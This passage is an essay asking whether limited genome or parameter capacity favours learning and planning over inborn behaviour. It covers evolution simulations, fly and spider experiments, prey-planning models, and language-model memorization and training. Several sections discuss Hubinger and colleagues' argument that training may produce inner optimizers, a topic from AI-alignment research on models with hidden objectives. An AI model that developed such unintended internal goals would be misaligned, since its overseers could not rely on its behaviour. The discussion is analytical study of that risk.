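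In the simulation, the wrong settings disappeared and the correct ones spread, but many genes still left their connections open. An individual with three open settings needs about eight of its 1,000 guesses. Under Hinton and Nowlan's scoring rule, this reduces its expected number of offspring by less than 1%, a difference so small that selection has little effect on it.

The genomes in this simulation had room for the complete solution, because an open setting took up as much space as a fixed one. Learning persisted because it was so quick that replacing it brought almost no benefit. An animal may therefore still have to learn something that its genome had room to encode.

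The 2004 fly experiment also tested the Baldwin effect, with mixed results. At the start, the flies laid 42% of their eggs on pineapple. By generation 46, populations selected for pineapple without quinine still laid only 41% to 43% there. Populations that had been able to learn laid 45% to 52% there, even when the researchers tested them without quinine. Learning had apparently helped make a preference for pineapple inborn. But among flies selected for orange, those that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference than those that could not.

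These results are not very secure, because insecticide accidentally killed half the pineapple populations at generation 27. But Mery offers a reasonable explanation for why learning might have opposite effects. Selection acts on where flies actually lay their eggs. If learning brings all the flies close to the right choice, it hides their inborn differences and slows the evolution of instinct. But if flies with a slightly better instinct also benefit more from learning, then learning exaggerates those differences and speeds up the evolution of instinct.

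### Trained agents that do not learn

In *Learning not to learn* (2020), Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler studied when learning benefits artificial agents. They trained recurrent networks over many simulated lifetimes. Feedback within these networks lets them respond to earlier events without changing their weights. Training rewarded success over a whole lifetime, and could produce either a network that learned from experience or one that always behaved the same way.

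In one task, the agent chose repeatedly between a safe option and an uncertain one that was worse on average but better in some lifetimes. A simplified example shows why both uncertainty and lifespan matter. Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of zero, while the uncertain option gives a reward that is constant within each lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with an average of −1. The agent loses one point on average by trying the uncertain option once, but it then knows whether to choose that option again.

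If the standard deviation between lifetimes is 2, the uncertain option is better in 31% of lifetimes. Knowing which option is better is worth 0.4 points per later choice on average, so a single try is worthwhile in a lifetime of four choices. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the uncertain option is better in only 2% of lifetimes, and a try isn't worthwhile unless the agent will make about 240 choices. In Lange and Sprekeler's task, the payoffs also fluctuated within a lifetime, so an agent needs more tries to find out which option is better, which makes learning less worthwhile.

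The trained agents followed the same pattern. When the differences between lifetimes were large and experience was informative, training produced agents that explored and adapted. Otherwise it produced agents with a fixed habit. Some fixed habits appeared in environments where adapting would have been very valuable but would have taken too long to benefit the agent within its lifetime.

Lange and Sprekeler concluded that animals should be born with behaviors that always work and with those too complex to learn in time. A shortage of DNA would favor almost the opposite, because the most complex behaviors take the most DNA to encode and so would be the best ones to leave to learning. The spider's inborn web-building fits the lifespan explanation better.

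### Many environments and limited selection

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a general model of how selection divides its effort between inborn policies and optimization by the individual. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the number of remaining possibilities in half. The base optimizer has P bits to spend and there are N environments, each of which requires a completely different policy. Giving individuals the ability to do x bits of optimization for themselves costs the base optimizer f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over the N environments, so the total optimization for each environment is

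(P − f(x))/N + x

The individual's contribution is not divided by N, because the individual only has to deal with the environment it is in. The base optimizer chooses the x that maximizes the total without using more than P.

Suppose f(x) = 10x. The total becomes P/N + x(1 − 10/N). When N is less than 10, the expression in brackets is negative, so the best choice is x = 0. When N is greater than 10, it is positive, so the base optimizer should put everything into the individual's own ability. With P = 1,000, inborn policies receive 200 bits each if there are 5 environments but 10 bits if there are 100. An individual that does its own optimization gets 100 bits in both cases.

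This all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that each extra unit of ability takes the same number of bits. If instead f(x) = x², each unit takes more bits than the last. With P = 10,000 and N = 100, the best choice is then x = 50, which uses 2,500 bits. The other 7,500 bits provide 75 for each of the 100 environments, for a total of 125. Putting all the bits into either inborn policies or individual ability would give only 100. A mixture of instinct and individual optimization can therefore also be the best choice in this model.

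Hubinger and colleagues use plants as an example of inborn policies in a diverse world. Because selection is spread over many different conditions, each of a plant's fixed responses must be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can use information about the conditions they are in. The fruit fly experiment had only two environments, so a constant cost per bit would have to be below two for learning to be advantageous. This is plausible because the flies could already learn, and selection only had to improve that ability.

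The model has no limit on genome length. P measures how much selection has taken place, and even a genome of unlimited length would contain only the policies that selection had produced. The model is therefore an argument from diversity, which Hubinger and colleagues present separately from their arguments about compression and the information funnel.

They call it a toy model and acknowledge that N depends on how one divides the world into environments. A forest with different trees in every valley could count as one environment or as hundreds. Environments usually have something in common, so an inborn policy for one is partly useful in another, which makes inborn policies more valuable than they are in the model. The model also assumes that building an individual with a given ability takes the same resources however many environments there are.

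### Experiments that vary the genome

None of these experiments or simulations varied the size of the genome. The fruit flies all belonged to the same species, and Hinton and Nowlan's individuals always had 20 genes. Lange and Sprekeler studied the effects of uncertainty, complexity and lifespan. These studies are good evidence that learning can spread without a shortage of DNA, but they cannot rule out that a shortage would make it spread further.

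The survival model gives some idea of how large that effect could be. In the g-network experiments on handwritten digits, untrained networks were 94% correct with the largest genome and 79% correct with the smallest. Suppose animals with these levels of inborn skill compete with the learner whose accuracy rises from 10% to 98% over 30 steps, and that mistakes are rarely fatal. The learner becomes more likely to be alive than the 94% animal after about 340 steps, but more likely than the 79% animal after about 70.

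A smaller genome could therefore make learning worthwhile for animals with much shorter lives, as long as the instructions for learning also fit in it. To test this, researchers would have to vary genome size and environmental variability independently, and let selection determine how much each individual learns.

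## Planning in mazes and in predator simulations

Planning, unlike learning, requires a world model, which predicts the results of each action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes this model from the planner that uses it. A world model can exist without a planner, as in software that generates video but makes no decisions.

A learner with no model needs DNA only for its learning rule and for what counts as a reward. A planner with an inborn model needs DNA for a search procedure, a goal and the model itself. If the planner learns its model, the genome has to encode how to build the model but not its contents.

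### One long maze

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that pressure to keep the program short could produce a general maze-solver even from training on a single long maze. The required length of the maze depends on the size of the program.

Suppose the route passes 1,000 junctions, each with a choice of left or right, and the turns follow no pattern. Listing the turns takes 1,000 bits. A simple search program tries one turn at each junction, backs up when it reaches a dead end, and tries the other. If its code is 250 characters long, at eight bits each, it takes 2,000 bits for a maze of any size. The list is shorter at 1,000 junctions, the two are equal at 2,000, and at 10,000 the program takes a fifth as many bits.

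The program also needs a way to perceive the maze and a test for whether it has reached the exit. If these take another 3,000 bits, the break-even point rises to 5,000 junctions, or five different mazes of 1,000 junctions each. An animal that already uses its eyes to find food would need less extra DNA. To back up correctly, the program has to record which turn it took at every junction on its current path. The genome doesn't have to encode those turns, but the brain must have room to store them.

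Searching also takes time. Suppose each wrong turn leads into a side passage that splits in two ten times in succession before it ends, and so contains 1,023 junctions. The program tries the wrong turn first about half the time, so it explores around 500 side passages, or half a million junctions, before it finds the exit. An animal that had inherited the list would pass only 1,000 junctions.

### What an inborn map takes

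The program in this example receives the maze as input. If the genome also had to supply the maze, the saving would disappear. An inherited map and search program would together specify the route, so they would need at least as many bits as the route's shortest description, which is about 1,000 bits when the turns follow no pattern.

An inborn map becomes worthwhile when it serves many goals. Suppose a territory has 1,000 junctions with three passages each. Naming a junction takes about ten bits, so a map that lists every junction's three neighbors takes 30,000 bits. A table that gives the right passage toward a single goal takes about 1.6 bits per junction, or 1,600 bits. If the program that searches the map takes another 2,000 bits, the map and program together take less space than separate tables once the animal has more than 20 goals.

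An animal with many goals may need a model anyway. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof extracts this model from the agent's choices. An inherited repertoire of behaviors that flexible would contain the same information, so encoding it in the genome would not save the bits that a model takes.

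Learning a map keeps its contents out of the genome, as when rat pups map each new place they explore, but the brain still has to store them. *MemoWM* (2026) measured a related trade-off in the memory of software agents. A larger world model took more parameters but reduced the bits needed to store each new experience, so the best model size rose with the number of experiences the agent kept. If brains face a similar trade-off, long-lived animals would gain the most from detailed models.

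Learned models also contain errors. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues' chapter objected that search generalizes well only if the searcher can accurately identify its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, had a perfect simulator because its programmers gave it the rules, but no animal has one. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict all of the next 14 steps correctly slightly less than half the time.

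*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested how far ahead learned models could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones. The expert typically took about 33 steps to finish a task. When the models predicted five steps ahead, even the best one could guide actions only toward targets within about 30% of that number of steps. Predicting more steps shifted the limit, but it took more computation and let errors accumulate for longer.

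### Simple rules and complicated policies

Planning saves the most when the rules of the world are simple but the right actions are complicated. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be true even when a single number describes the whole situation. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built tasks around logic puzzles in which many yes-or-no variables must satisfy a list of conditions. Checking an answer is easy, so a small network with few layers can represent the rules. Under standard assumptions about computation, no such network can represent the best policy, because the network would have to solve every puzzle of this type.

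A planner that knows the rules still has to solve the puzzle. Thirty two-valued variables have about a billion combinations, and the time any known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The planner's description is short because it does most of its computation only when an answer is needed.

Feng and Zhong also constructed a class of tasks without this advantage, in which the best policy is about as easy to represent as the rules. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few simple heuristics are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. At the other extreme, one of their readers proposed a game in which a player adds A or B to a string of letters each turn, and a standard scrambling function then replaces the string with its output. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit of the result is 1. Scrambling leaves no pattern for a heuristic to exploit,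 so a player who cannot search wins about half the time, but one who simulates ten different sequences will find a winning one about 99.9% of the time.

It is hard to say which of these tasks an animal's life resembles. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, found that neural networks approximated the physics of several simulated bodies more accurately than the long-term value of each action. But an animal can act well without knowing those values. In Feng and Zhong's second class of tasks, the values are complex even though the best policy is simple.

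### Prey on a grid

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, studied which surroundings make planning useful. They simulated prey that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator about 1.5 times as fast as the prey chased it on 75% of moves and moved at random on the rest.

Some of the prey planned each move by using tree search to simulate up to 5,000 future states, including the predator's likely responses. This let them look about six moves ahead, although reaching safety took at least 14. Other prey acted from habit, choosing a complete path from a library of paths on which planning prey had survived. They favored paths that had worked well before and followed the chosen path to the end whatever the predator did.

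The first simulations represented open water, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing farther improved survival and made simulating additional states more useful. But the successful paths were nearly all alike and kept to the edges of the grid, so habit did about as well as the deepest planning.

On simulated land, only obstacles blocked the prey's view. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 grids at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit at the middle levels, where obstacles filled roughly 8% to 15% of the cells. There the prey could hide behind an obstacle or draw the predator to one side, and the right choice depended on what the predator did. In nearly open grids and in very cluttered ones, a few standard paths worked well and planning had no significant advantage. The benefit of planning also depended on how far the prey could see. In the grids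 with the most varied escape routes, planning prey that could see only five cells or fewer did no better than habitual prey that could see farther.

Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with ecologists' measurements of real habitats and concluded that the best terrain for planning resembles savanna, with patches of open ground and cover. They suggest that planning is connected to vertebrates moving onto land some 380 million years ago, when the range of vision increased about a hundredfold. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most things a fish can see are within striking range, so fish depend on very fast escape responses.

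On this account, planning evolved because animals could see far enough across patchy terrain to have both time to plan and options to choose from. Genome size plays no role. The simulations gave the planning prey a map, an accurate model of the predator and a search procedure, and gave the habitual prey a library of proven paths. Because none of this had to be encoded in a genome, the simulations can't show whether planning reduces the amount of DNA needed.

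The map does take little space, at most 225 bits at one bit per cell. A path of 19 moves, the average length of an episode in open water, takes 38 bits, so a library of six paths is slightly larger than the map. But real terrain differs from place to place, so an animal would have to learn whichever one it used.

The comparison also favored planning, because habitual prey followed a fixed route and could not react to the predator once they had set off. Real animals can react without planning, so their best innate behaviors would be harder to beat than a fixed route. An inborn rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator" might recover much of the planners' advantage while using very few bits of the genome.

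### Route planning in jumping spiders

If seeing far in complex terrain makes planning useful, small animals with good eyes might plan too. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spider, eats other spiders and often approaches them by a roundabout route. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an experiment in which a spider on a pedestal could see prey in one of two trays, each at the end of a bent metal rod. After looking around, the spider climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even when this meant walking away from the prey and losing sight of it.

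In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) review a stricter version of this test. Each spider looked out from a tower at two boxes, one with lures made from prey spiders and one with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and surrounding water discouraged shortcuts. Once the spider had climbed down, the experimenters emptied both boxes so that it could not navigate by looking at the lures. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the walkway that led to the lures. Each spider took the test only once, without training, so it could not have found the route by trial and error.

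*Portia* also seems to remember what it has seen. In another experiment, a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds just before the spider could attack. The spiders attacked less often if the experimenters had meanwhile swapped it for prey of a different species or color, but turning the prey to face another way made no difference.

Cross and colleagues consider these abilities innate and argue that *Portia* works out solutions internally before it acts. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reaches a similar conclusion from a test in which 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders mostly chose the correct route. *Extended spider cognition* says more cautiously that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". A spider could make the same choices by a simpler procedure, tracing the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the near end, remembering where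 that is, and going there. It would be following a visual rule without comparing the consequences of different actions, so it would not strictly be planning.

In either case, the ability needs only a small brain. Cross and colleagues report that even much larger spiders are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons. If *Portia* had 50,000 neurons, each with as many connections as a fruit fly's, listing its connections would take about 15 million bits. A genome as small as the fruit fly's could hold about 20 times that much. *Portia* therefore probably has no genomic bottleneck, and if it does plan, planning can evolve without a shortage of DNA, just as learning did in worms.

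The spider's small brain may be slow, however. In a test of whether *Portia* noticed changes in the number of prey, it normally took a minute or longer to respond, compared with a few seconds at most for primates in similar tests. *Portia* can be slow because many of its prey sit still in their webs.

### Half a second to decide

Short programs are often slow. For example, one can sort ten cards by shuffling them until they happen to be in order. The instructions fit on one line, but ten cards have 3.6 million possible orders, so this takes millions of shuffles on average. Description length does not measure running time. With a fixed budget of time and memory, every option that a search considers uses resources that could have gone into better heuristics. This objection to the compression argument was first made about trained networks. Whether language models search internally is still disputed,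 but the objection also applies to brains.

If a prey animal has half a second to respond to an attack, and each step from one neuron to the next takes five milliseconds, its brain can perform about 100 steps in a row. Six moves, each in one of four directions, can form 4,096 sequences. Considering them one at a time would take about 20 seconds, even at one step per sequence. The brain could consider many at once with parallel copies of one circuit, which would need little extra DNA but many neurons and a lot of energy.

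Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, compared live mice with a simulated planner at evading a robot. Two mice crossed an arena about 2.3 meters wide while the robot tried to get close enough to hit them with a puff of air. The mice avoided the puff on 86% of 230 runs. In simulation, a standard tree search had to examine 175,000 branches before each move to do as well. A mouse running at average speed passes from one cell of the arena to the next in about 150 milliseconds, and a computer could examine only about 1,000 branches in that time. Examining all 175,000 would take roughly 20 seconds per move.

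The researchers then restricted the search to routes between places where the terrain changes from closed to open. This planner needed only about 100 branches and did about as well as the mice against the real robot. Mugan and MacIver had already found a similar result in which prey survived about as often when they followed habits in enclosed areas and planned only on entering open ones as when they planned all the time. An animal that plans under time pressure therefore also needs to know when and where planning is worthwhile, and its genome has to encode either that knowledge or a way of acquiring it.

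Mice may survive as much through caution as through planning. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared eight mice with an artificial agent that learned a model of the arena and planned with it. The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the agent about 80%. Mice paused near the entrance to look around and followed the walls on about 70% of runs, whereas the agent headed straight for the goal. After one puff of air, a mouse avoided the robot from then on, while the agent needed several. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to risk avoidance inherited from millions of years of evolution.

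Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles might show less evidence of planning than mammals and birds because planning takes time. Many reptiles live on land, see well and form maps of their surroundings, but their brains may be too small or slow to search those maps quickly.

Heuristics are a poor substitute for search in environments with few regularities, such as a randomly built maze. An animal with time to spare can also plan first and store the result. In Mugan and MacIver's example, an animal entering a new territory might at first plan its routes around a predator's den and later follow them by habit.

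### Planners compared with learners

The compression argument is much weaker for planners than for learners. In the maze, nearly all the compression comes from leaving the turns out of the genome. The genome of an animal that explores by trial and error and remembers what worked can leave them out too. That animal needs no model or search procedure, so its genome could be shorter than the planner's. A shortage of DNA alone would therefore favor the simplest learner. Hubinger and colleagues' model of diverse environments doesn't favor planners over learners either, because it counts how much optimization an individual does, whatever the method.

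The case for planners is stronger if the animal has to meet a higher standard of behavior. A trial-and-error learner has to start again when its goal moves, and it can't learn from an encounter that kills it. Espinosa and colleagues chose a planner for this reason. They note that AlphaGo, a Go program, played millions of games before it beat a champion, which would have been impossible if each defeat had erased everything it knew. A planner with a learned map might be the shortest design that lets an animal reliably survive its first encounter with a predator in patchy terrain.

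To benefit from planning, an animal needs an accurate model, enough time to search it, and choices that simple rules handle badly. To benefit from learning, it needs only experience that is a good guide and a life long enough to use it. The evidence on how learning evolves is also more direct, because Mery and Kawecki produced flies that learned better by selecting which ones reproduced. The evidence on why planning evolved comes from simulated prey and from animals that could already find their way, and none of it connects planning to genome size.

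## Large language models trained by gradient descent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Gradient descent sets the network's weights directly, so training has no genomic bottleneck. Training might still restrict information in some other way and so favor networks that learn or plan.

### Two ratios

The code-to-system ratio compares the size of an inherited code with the size of the system it builds. It is about one in 600,000 for a human, and was between one in 322 and one in 1,038 for the g-networks that encoded digit recognition. For a language model it is about one, because the weights that a developer stores or releases are the working system.

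The record-to-data ratio is the amount of information a system stores divided by the amount of data that information came from. The ratio is tiny for a genome too. Even if each of the quadrillions of lives Zador mentions supplied only one bit, the human genome could hold less than one in 100,000 of those bits.

Only the record-to-data ratio can be small for a language model. A small ratio limits how many separate facts and examples the network can keep, which favors storing general rules instead. But those rules might cover grammar or arithmetic, and need not include a procedure for learning or planning.

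### How much a trillion weights can hold

The French company Mistral unveiled its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026) gives its size as one trillion parameters. Mistral says the model is open-weight, meaning others can download the weights, and that it has a mixture-of-experts design. Such a network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

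At 16 bits per weight, a trillion weights take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. That is about 2,700 times the human genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits, but a list of the human brain's connections would be about 230 times larger than the weights.

A weight that takes 16 bits to store holds less than 16 bits of useful information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information models hold by training small language models on random strings of tokens. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the next token, so a model can improve only by memorizing. The researchers knew exactly how many bits the strings contained. They calculated how many bits it took to encode the strings with the trained model's help, and counted the reduction as memorized information.

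As the number of strings grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%. The overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with random labels on a different family of networks and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

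| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters (bits) | Multiple of the human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit storage | 16 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2,700 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 600 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 2 × 10¹² | 330 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 130 |

Applying any of these estimates to Mistral Large 4 is a big extrapolation. The largest model for which Morris and colleagues tabulate a capacity has 6.9 million parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has about 150,000 times as many. *Physics of Language Models* found that a mixture-of-experts design reduced capacity by a factor of 1.3, and that rounding the weights to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. If both losses applied, a trillion parameters would still hold about 90 times as much information as the genome.

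That is room for a huge number of ready-made answers. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which its authors believe is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

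### Thirty-three trillion tokens

A model's capacity may be large compared with a genome but small compared with its training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the model's vocabulary as 129,280 tokens, so each token takes at most 17 bits to specify.

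The training text therefore takes up to 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 5.8 × 10¹² bits, or about 1% of the text. The percentage could be higher, because much of any text is predictable. If a good compression program needed four bits per token, the model could hold about 4%. The percentage could also be lower, because DeepSeek stores most of the expert weights at four bits each. At 0.7 bits per parameter, the model could hold 0.2% of the uncompressed text.

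Morris and colleagues studied what happens when the training data exceed a model's capacity. They distinguish memorizing the answer to a question such as "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" from learning to do the arithmetic. Models they trained on real text memorized individual examples until their capacity was full. With larger datasets, the models memorized individual examples less and began to learn reusable patterns.

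This is the closest thing to a genomic bottleneck in ordinary training, since a shortage of capacity came with a shift toward general rules. But the limit applies to the model's total capacity, not to any one skill. The animal that meets 1,000 kinds of situation needs a 3,000-bit table of actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold nearly two billion such tables, so a lack of room would not force it to replace any particular table with a planner. Pressure to do so can come only from competition for capacity, since whatever one skill frees can be used for something else that improves the predictions.

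DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, on nearly the same amount of text. By the same calculation, it can hold about 0.2% of its data, compared with 1% for the larger model. DeepSeek reports that Flash did worse on tests of knowledge but about as well on reasoning when it could write longer chains of thought. It still trailed on the most difficult agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. The tighter limit therefore removed facts more readily than procedures, but it didn't make Flash a better reasoner than the larger model.

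### The training program as a genome

Engineers write a training program and a description of the network's architecture, which training turns into a much larger set of weights. The code-to-system ratio for a language model can therefore be calculated using what engineers write as the code, rather than the weights. If the program has 100,000 lines of 40 characters each, at eight bits per character, it takes 3.2 × 10⁷ bits. This is 1/500,000 of the size of Mistral Large 4's weights at 16 bits each, which is close to the human ratio.

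In this comparison, the trained weights correspond to an adult's synapses and the training text corresponds to a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent is then the inner loop, and the engineers are the outer loop.

Engineers select among designs. Engineers at DeepSeek, for example, tried an existing way of widening the connections between layers, found that it often made training unstable in deep networks, and added a mathematical constraint to prevent this. But gradient descent never changes the training program, and no size limit forces engineers to shorten it. The program specifies a learner because engineers wrote one, so its brevity isn't evidence that the trained weights contain another learner or a planner.

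### The bias toward simple functions

Training could also favor short descriptions in a model that has room for longer ones. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias as the tendency of neural networks to favor simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. This bias is not always helpful, because the more complex hypotheses may be more robust.

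According to the same paper, larger networks often show this bias. Even small networks can represent complicated functions, but larger ones seem to have an additional preference for simple functions that helps prevent overfitting. A genomic bottleneck would have the opposite relationship to size, because a smaller genome forces simpler wiring. If simplicity bias increases with the number of parameters, a shortage of parameters can't be its cause.

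*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether a function that is simple for a network also has a short description. A network tends to give the same answer to similar inputs unless the training data distinguish them. The paper adds that large language models face far too many cases where similar inputs need different answers, which makes it difficult and costly to get them to reason soundly.

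Parity illustrates the mismatch. A one-line program can compute whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones, but changing any single digit reverses the answer. Planning is often just as sensitive to small changes. One extra wall in a maze may change the whole route, although the program that finds the route stays the same. A preference for smooth functions could therefore disfavor a planner even if the planner has the shorter description.

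The order in which training finds solutions matters too. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats this as a competition between the timescales of memorization and generalization. Even a short general procedure could lose that competition because it takes too long to learn.

### Solutions that leave parameters free

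Wentworth suggests, based on a counting argument, that evolution and gradient descent compress by default. Suppose a network has N parameters, and a solution works as long as M of them have particular values, whatever the values of the other N − M. If M is smaller, more settings of the network contain that solution, so a search that moves in small steps, as both evolution and gradient descent do, is more likely to find one of them.

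Suppose each parameter is a single bit, the table of actions fixes 3,000 parameters, and a planner that does the same job fixes 2,000. The settings that contain the planner then outnumber those that contain the table by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network, because each extra free parameter doubles both numbers.

Junk DNA corresponds to the free parameters. Wentworth's argument therefore implies compression even in a genome with plenty of spare room, and in trained networks for the same reason. If he is right, the lack of an information funnel matters much less than Hubinger and colleagues thought.

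Wentworth called this a quick sketch, and it is hard to apply to language models for several reasons. Gradient descent doesn't set parameters at random. Training can build a table one entry at a time, with each entry improving performance slightly, but a half-built planner may be useless.

The argument also assumes that the network has more parameters than it needs, which is doubtful for a model that can hold only 1% of its training text. Any parameters that a compact solution left free would soon be useful for storing something else. Compression could still be worthwhile, but the reason would be competition for capacity, not that most settings of the network contain the compact solution.

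A third difficulty is that the planner may not be compact. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed series of layers. A program can reuse the same code for every step of a search, but a transformer that searches within a single pass needs separate weights for steps in different layers. M therefore grows with the length of the search, as it does for the Boolean circuits that Hubinger and colleagues discussed.

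### Selection over whole lifetimes

Quintin Pope, another AI alignment researcher, argued that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because of how it divides optimization between genetic change and learning within a lifetime. He estimated that a brain updates itself about twice a second, or 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the population's mix of genes. Except in species with culture, nearly everything individuals learned is lost when they die.

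Pope calculated that if each human generation passed on even one ten-thousandth of what it learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Gradient descent has no such losses, because every adjustment stays in the weights and the next one builds on it. Training can store knowledge directly, so there is less need for an inner learner that acquires it again each time. Pope added that developers would have little reason to copy evolution's arrangement, because training one large model gives better results than dividing the same computing power among millions of small models with slightly different designs.

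Pope argued against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead as humans did. He did not deny that networks can learn from their inputs. One reader replied that human abilities jumped a second time, once enough modern humans lived together, and suspected that the explanation lies more in general facts about intelligence than in the particular mechanisms of evolution.

As a rough test for an inner optimizer like the one evolution produced, Pope suggested looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. DeepSeek-V4 can take in a million tokens at once. If each token counts as one update to the model's internal state, a single input provides at most a million updates, about 1/1,200 of Pope's figure for a human generation. Even this count favors the model, because its weights don't change while it processes the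 input.

### Updates from single examples

A participant in a forum discussion about AI risk made a related argument that evolution should favor procedures useful in many situations much more strongly than gradient descent does. A mutation has an animal's entire life to prove useful, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes to the weights would improve the prediction on each training example and averages those changes over a batch. The participant estimated that a neuron in the human cortex fires about 240 million times over 50 years, while a unit in a language model is used once per training example.

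One reply is that averaging already favors general changes. Suppose every example in a batch of 10,000 pushes toward the same general change with strength 1 and toward its own individual change with strength 10. If the individual changes are unrelated to each other, they largely cancel out, and their combined strength in the average is 10/√10,000, or 0.1, while the general change keeps its strength of 1.

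One commenter made this point without the numbers and added that training methods usually carry momentum from one batch to the next, which has a similar effect. The commenter also mentioned gradient agreement filtering, which discards updates that conflict between examples and so should further encourage generalization. Morris and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they trained their models in the ordinary way and found a shift from memorizing to general patterns.

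Long texts also weaken the claim that each unit works only once per example. A model uses the same weights at every token of a document, and training adjusts them to improve predictions throughout it. Training therefore favors changes that help the model use an early paragraph to predict a later one, so the model can learn how to use new information as well as the information itself.

The participants disagreed about whether gradient descent can build complicated procedures more easily than evolution. The person who proposed the argument conceded that gradient descent changes many weights at once, and thought this might let it assemble algorithms whose steps are useful only in combination. Another participant replied that gradient descent also needs each small change to be beneficial, and that its steps are even smaller than evolution's, but wasn't sure how grokking fitted in.

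### Reasoning as a longer lifetime

Newer training methods give each example a much longer "lifetime". In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on how well the whole attempt turns out. One commenter pointed out that the argument about single examples implies that such models are particularly dangerous, because each unit fires many more times before the reward arrives.

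The amount of feedback also becomes more like evolution's. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, each token provides up to 17 bits of information about the right answer. If a reasoning attempt of 100,000 tokens is graded only as a pass or a fail, the reward provides at most one bit for the whole attempt. Natural selection provides only a few bits per lifetime. Most of what happens in the attempt is also lost when it ends, as an animal's memories are when it dies.

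But the reward still changes the weights directly, and the weights can hold trillions of bits. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, while each animal has to learn about the world for itself.

DeepSeek's method combines both kinds of feedback. The company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded whole attempts. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions for each token in text that the single model had written.

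Long reasoning also removes one obstacle to search. The model uses the same weights for every token and can read what it has already written, so it can repeat a search step many times without a separate set of weights for each repetition. A search too long to fit into one pass then needs few parameters.

The best evidence for such a search is in the written reasoning. Models propose an approach, identify an error in it, and back up to try another, much as a maze-solving program does at a dead end. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash results also fit, because the model has less than a fifth as many parameters but made up the difference in reasoning by writing more. Running a short search procedure for longer would produce that result, but so would a long calculation that never compares alternatives, and the scores can't distinguish the two. Visible backtracking also doesn't establish that the model represents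 an objective internally, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires.

### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called it that because pretraining is a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge and ability, which reinforcement learning can then build on.

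Karpathy was careful not to take the comparison too far. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must somehow encode that ability in DNA. Language models instead learn by imitating what people have put on the internet, and he described the result as a ghost or spirit rather than an animal.

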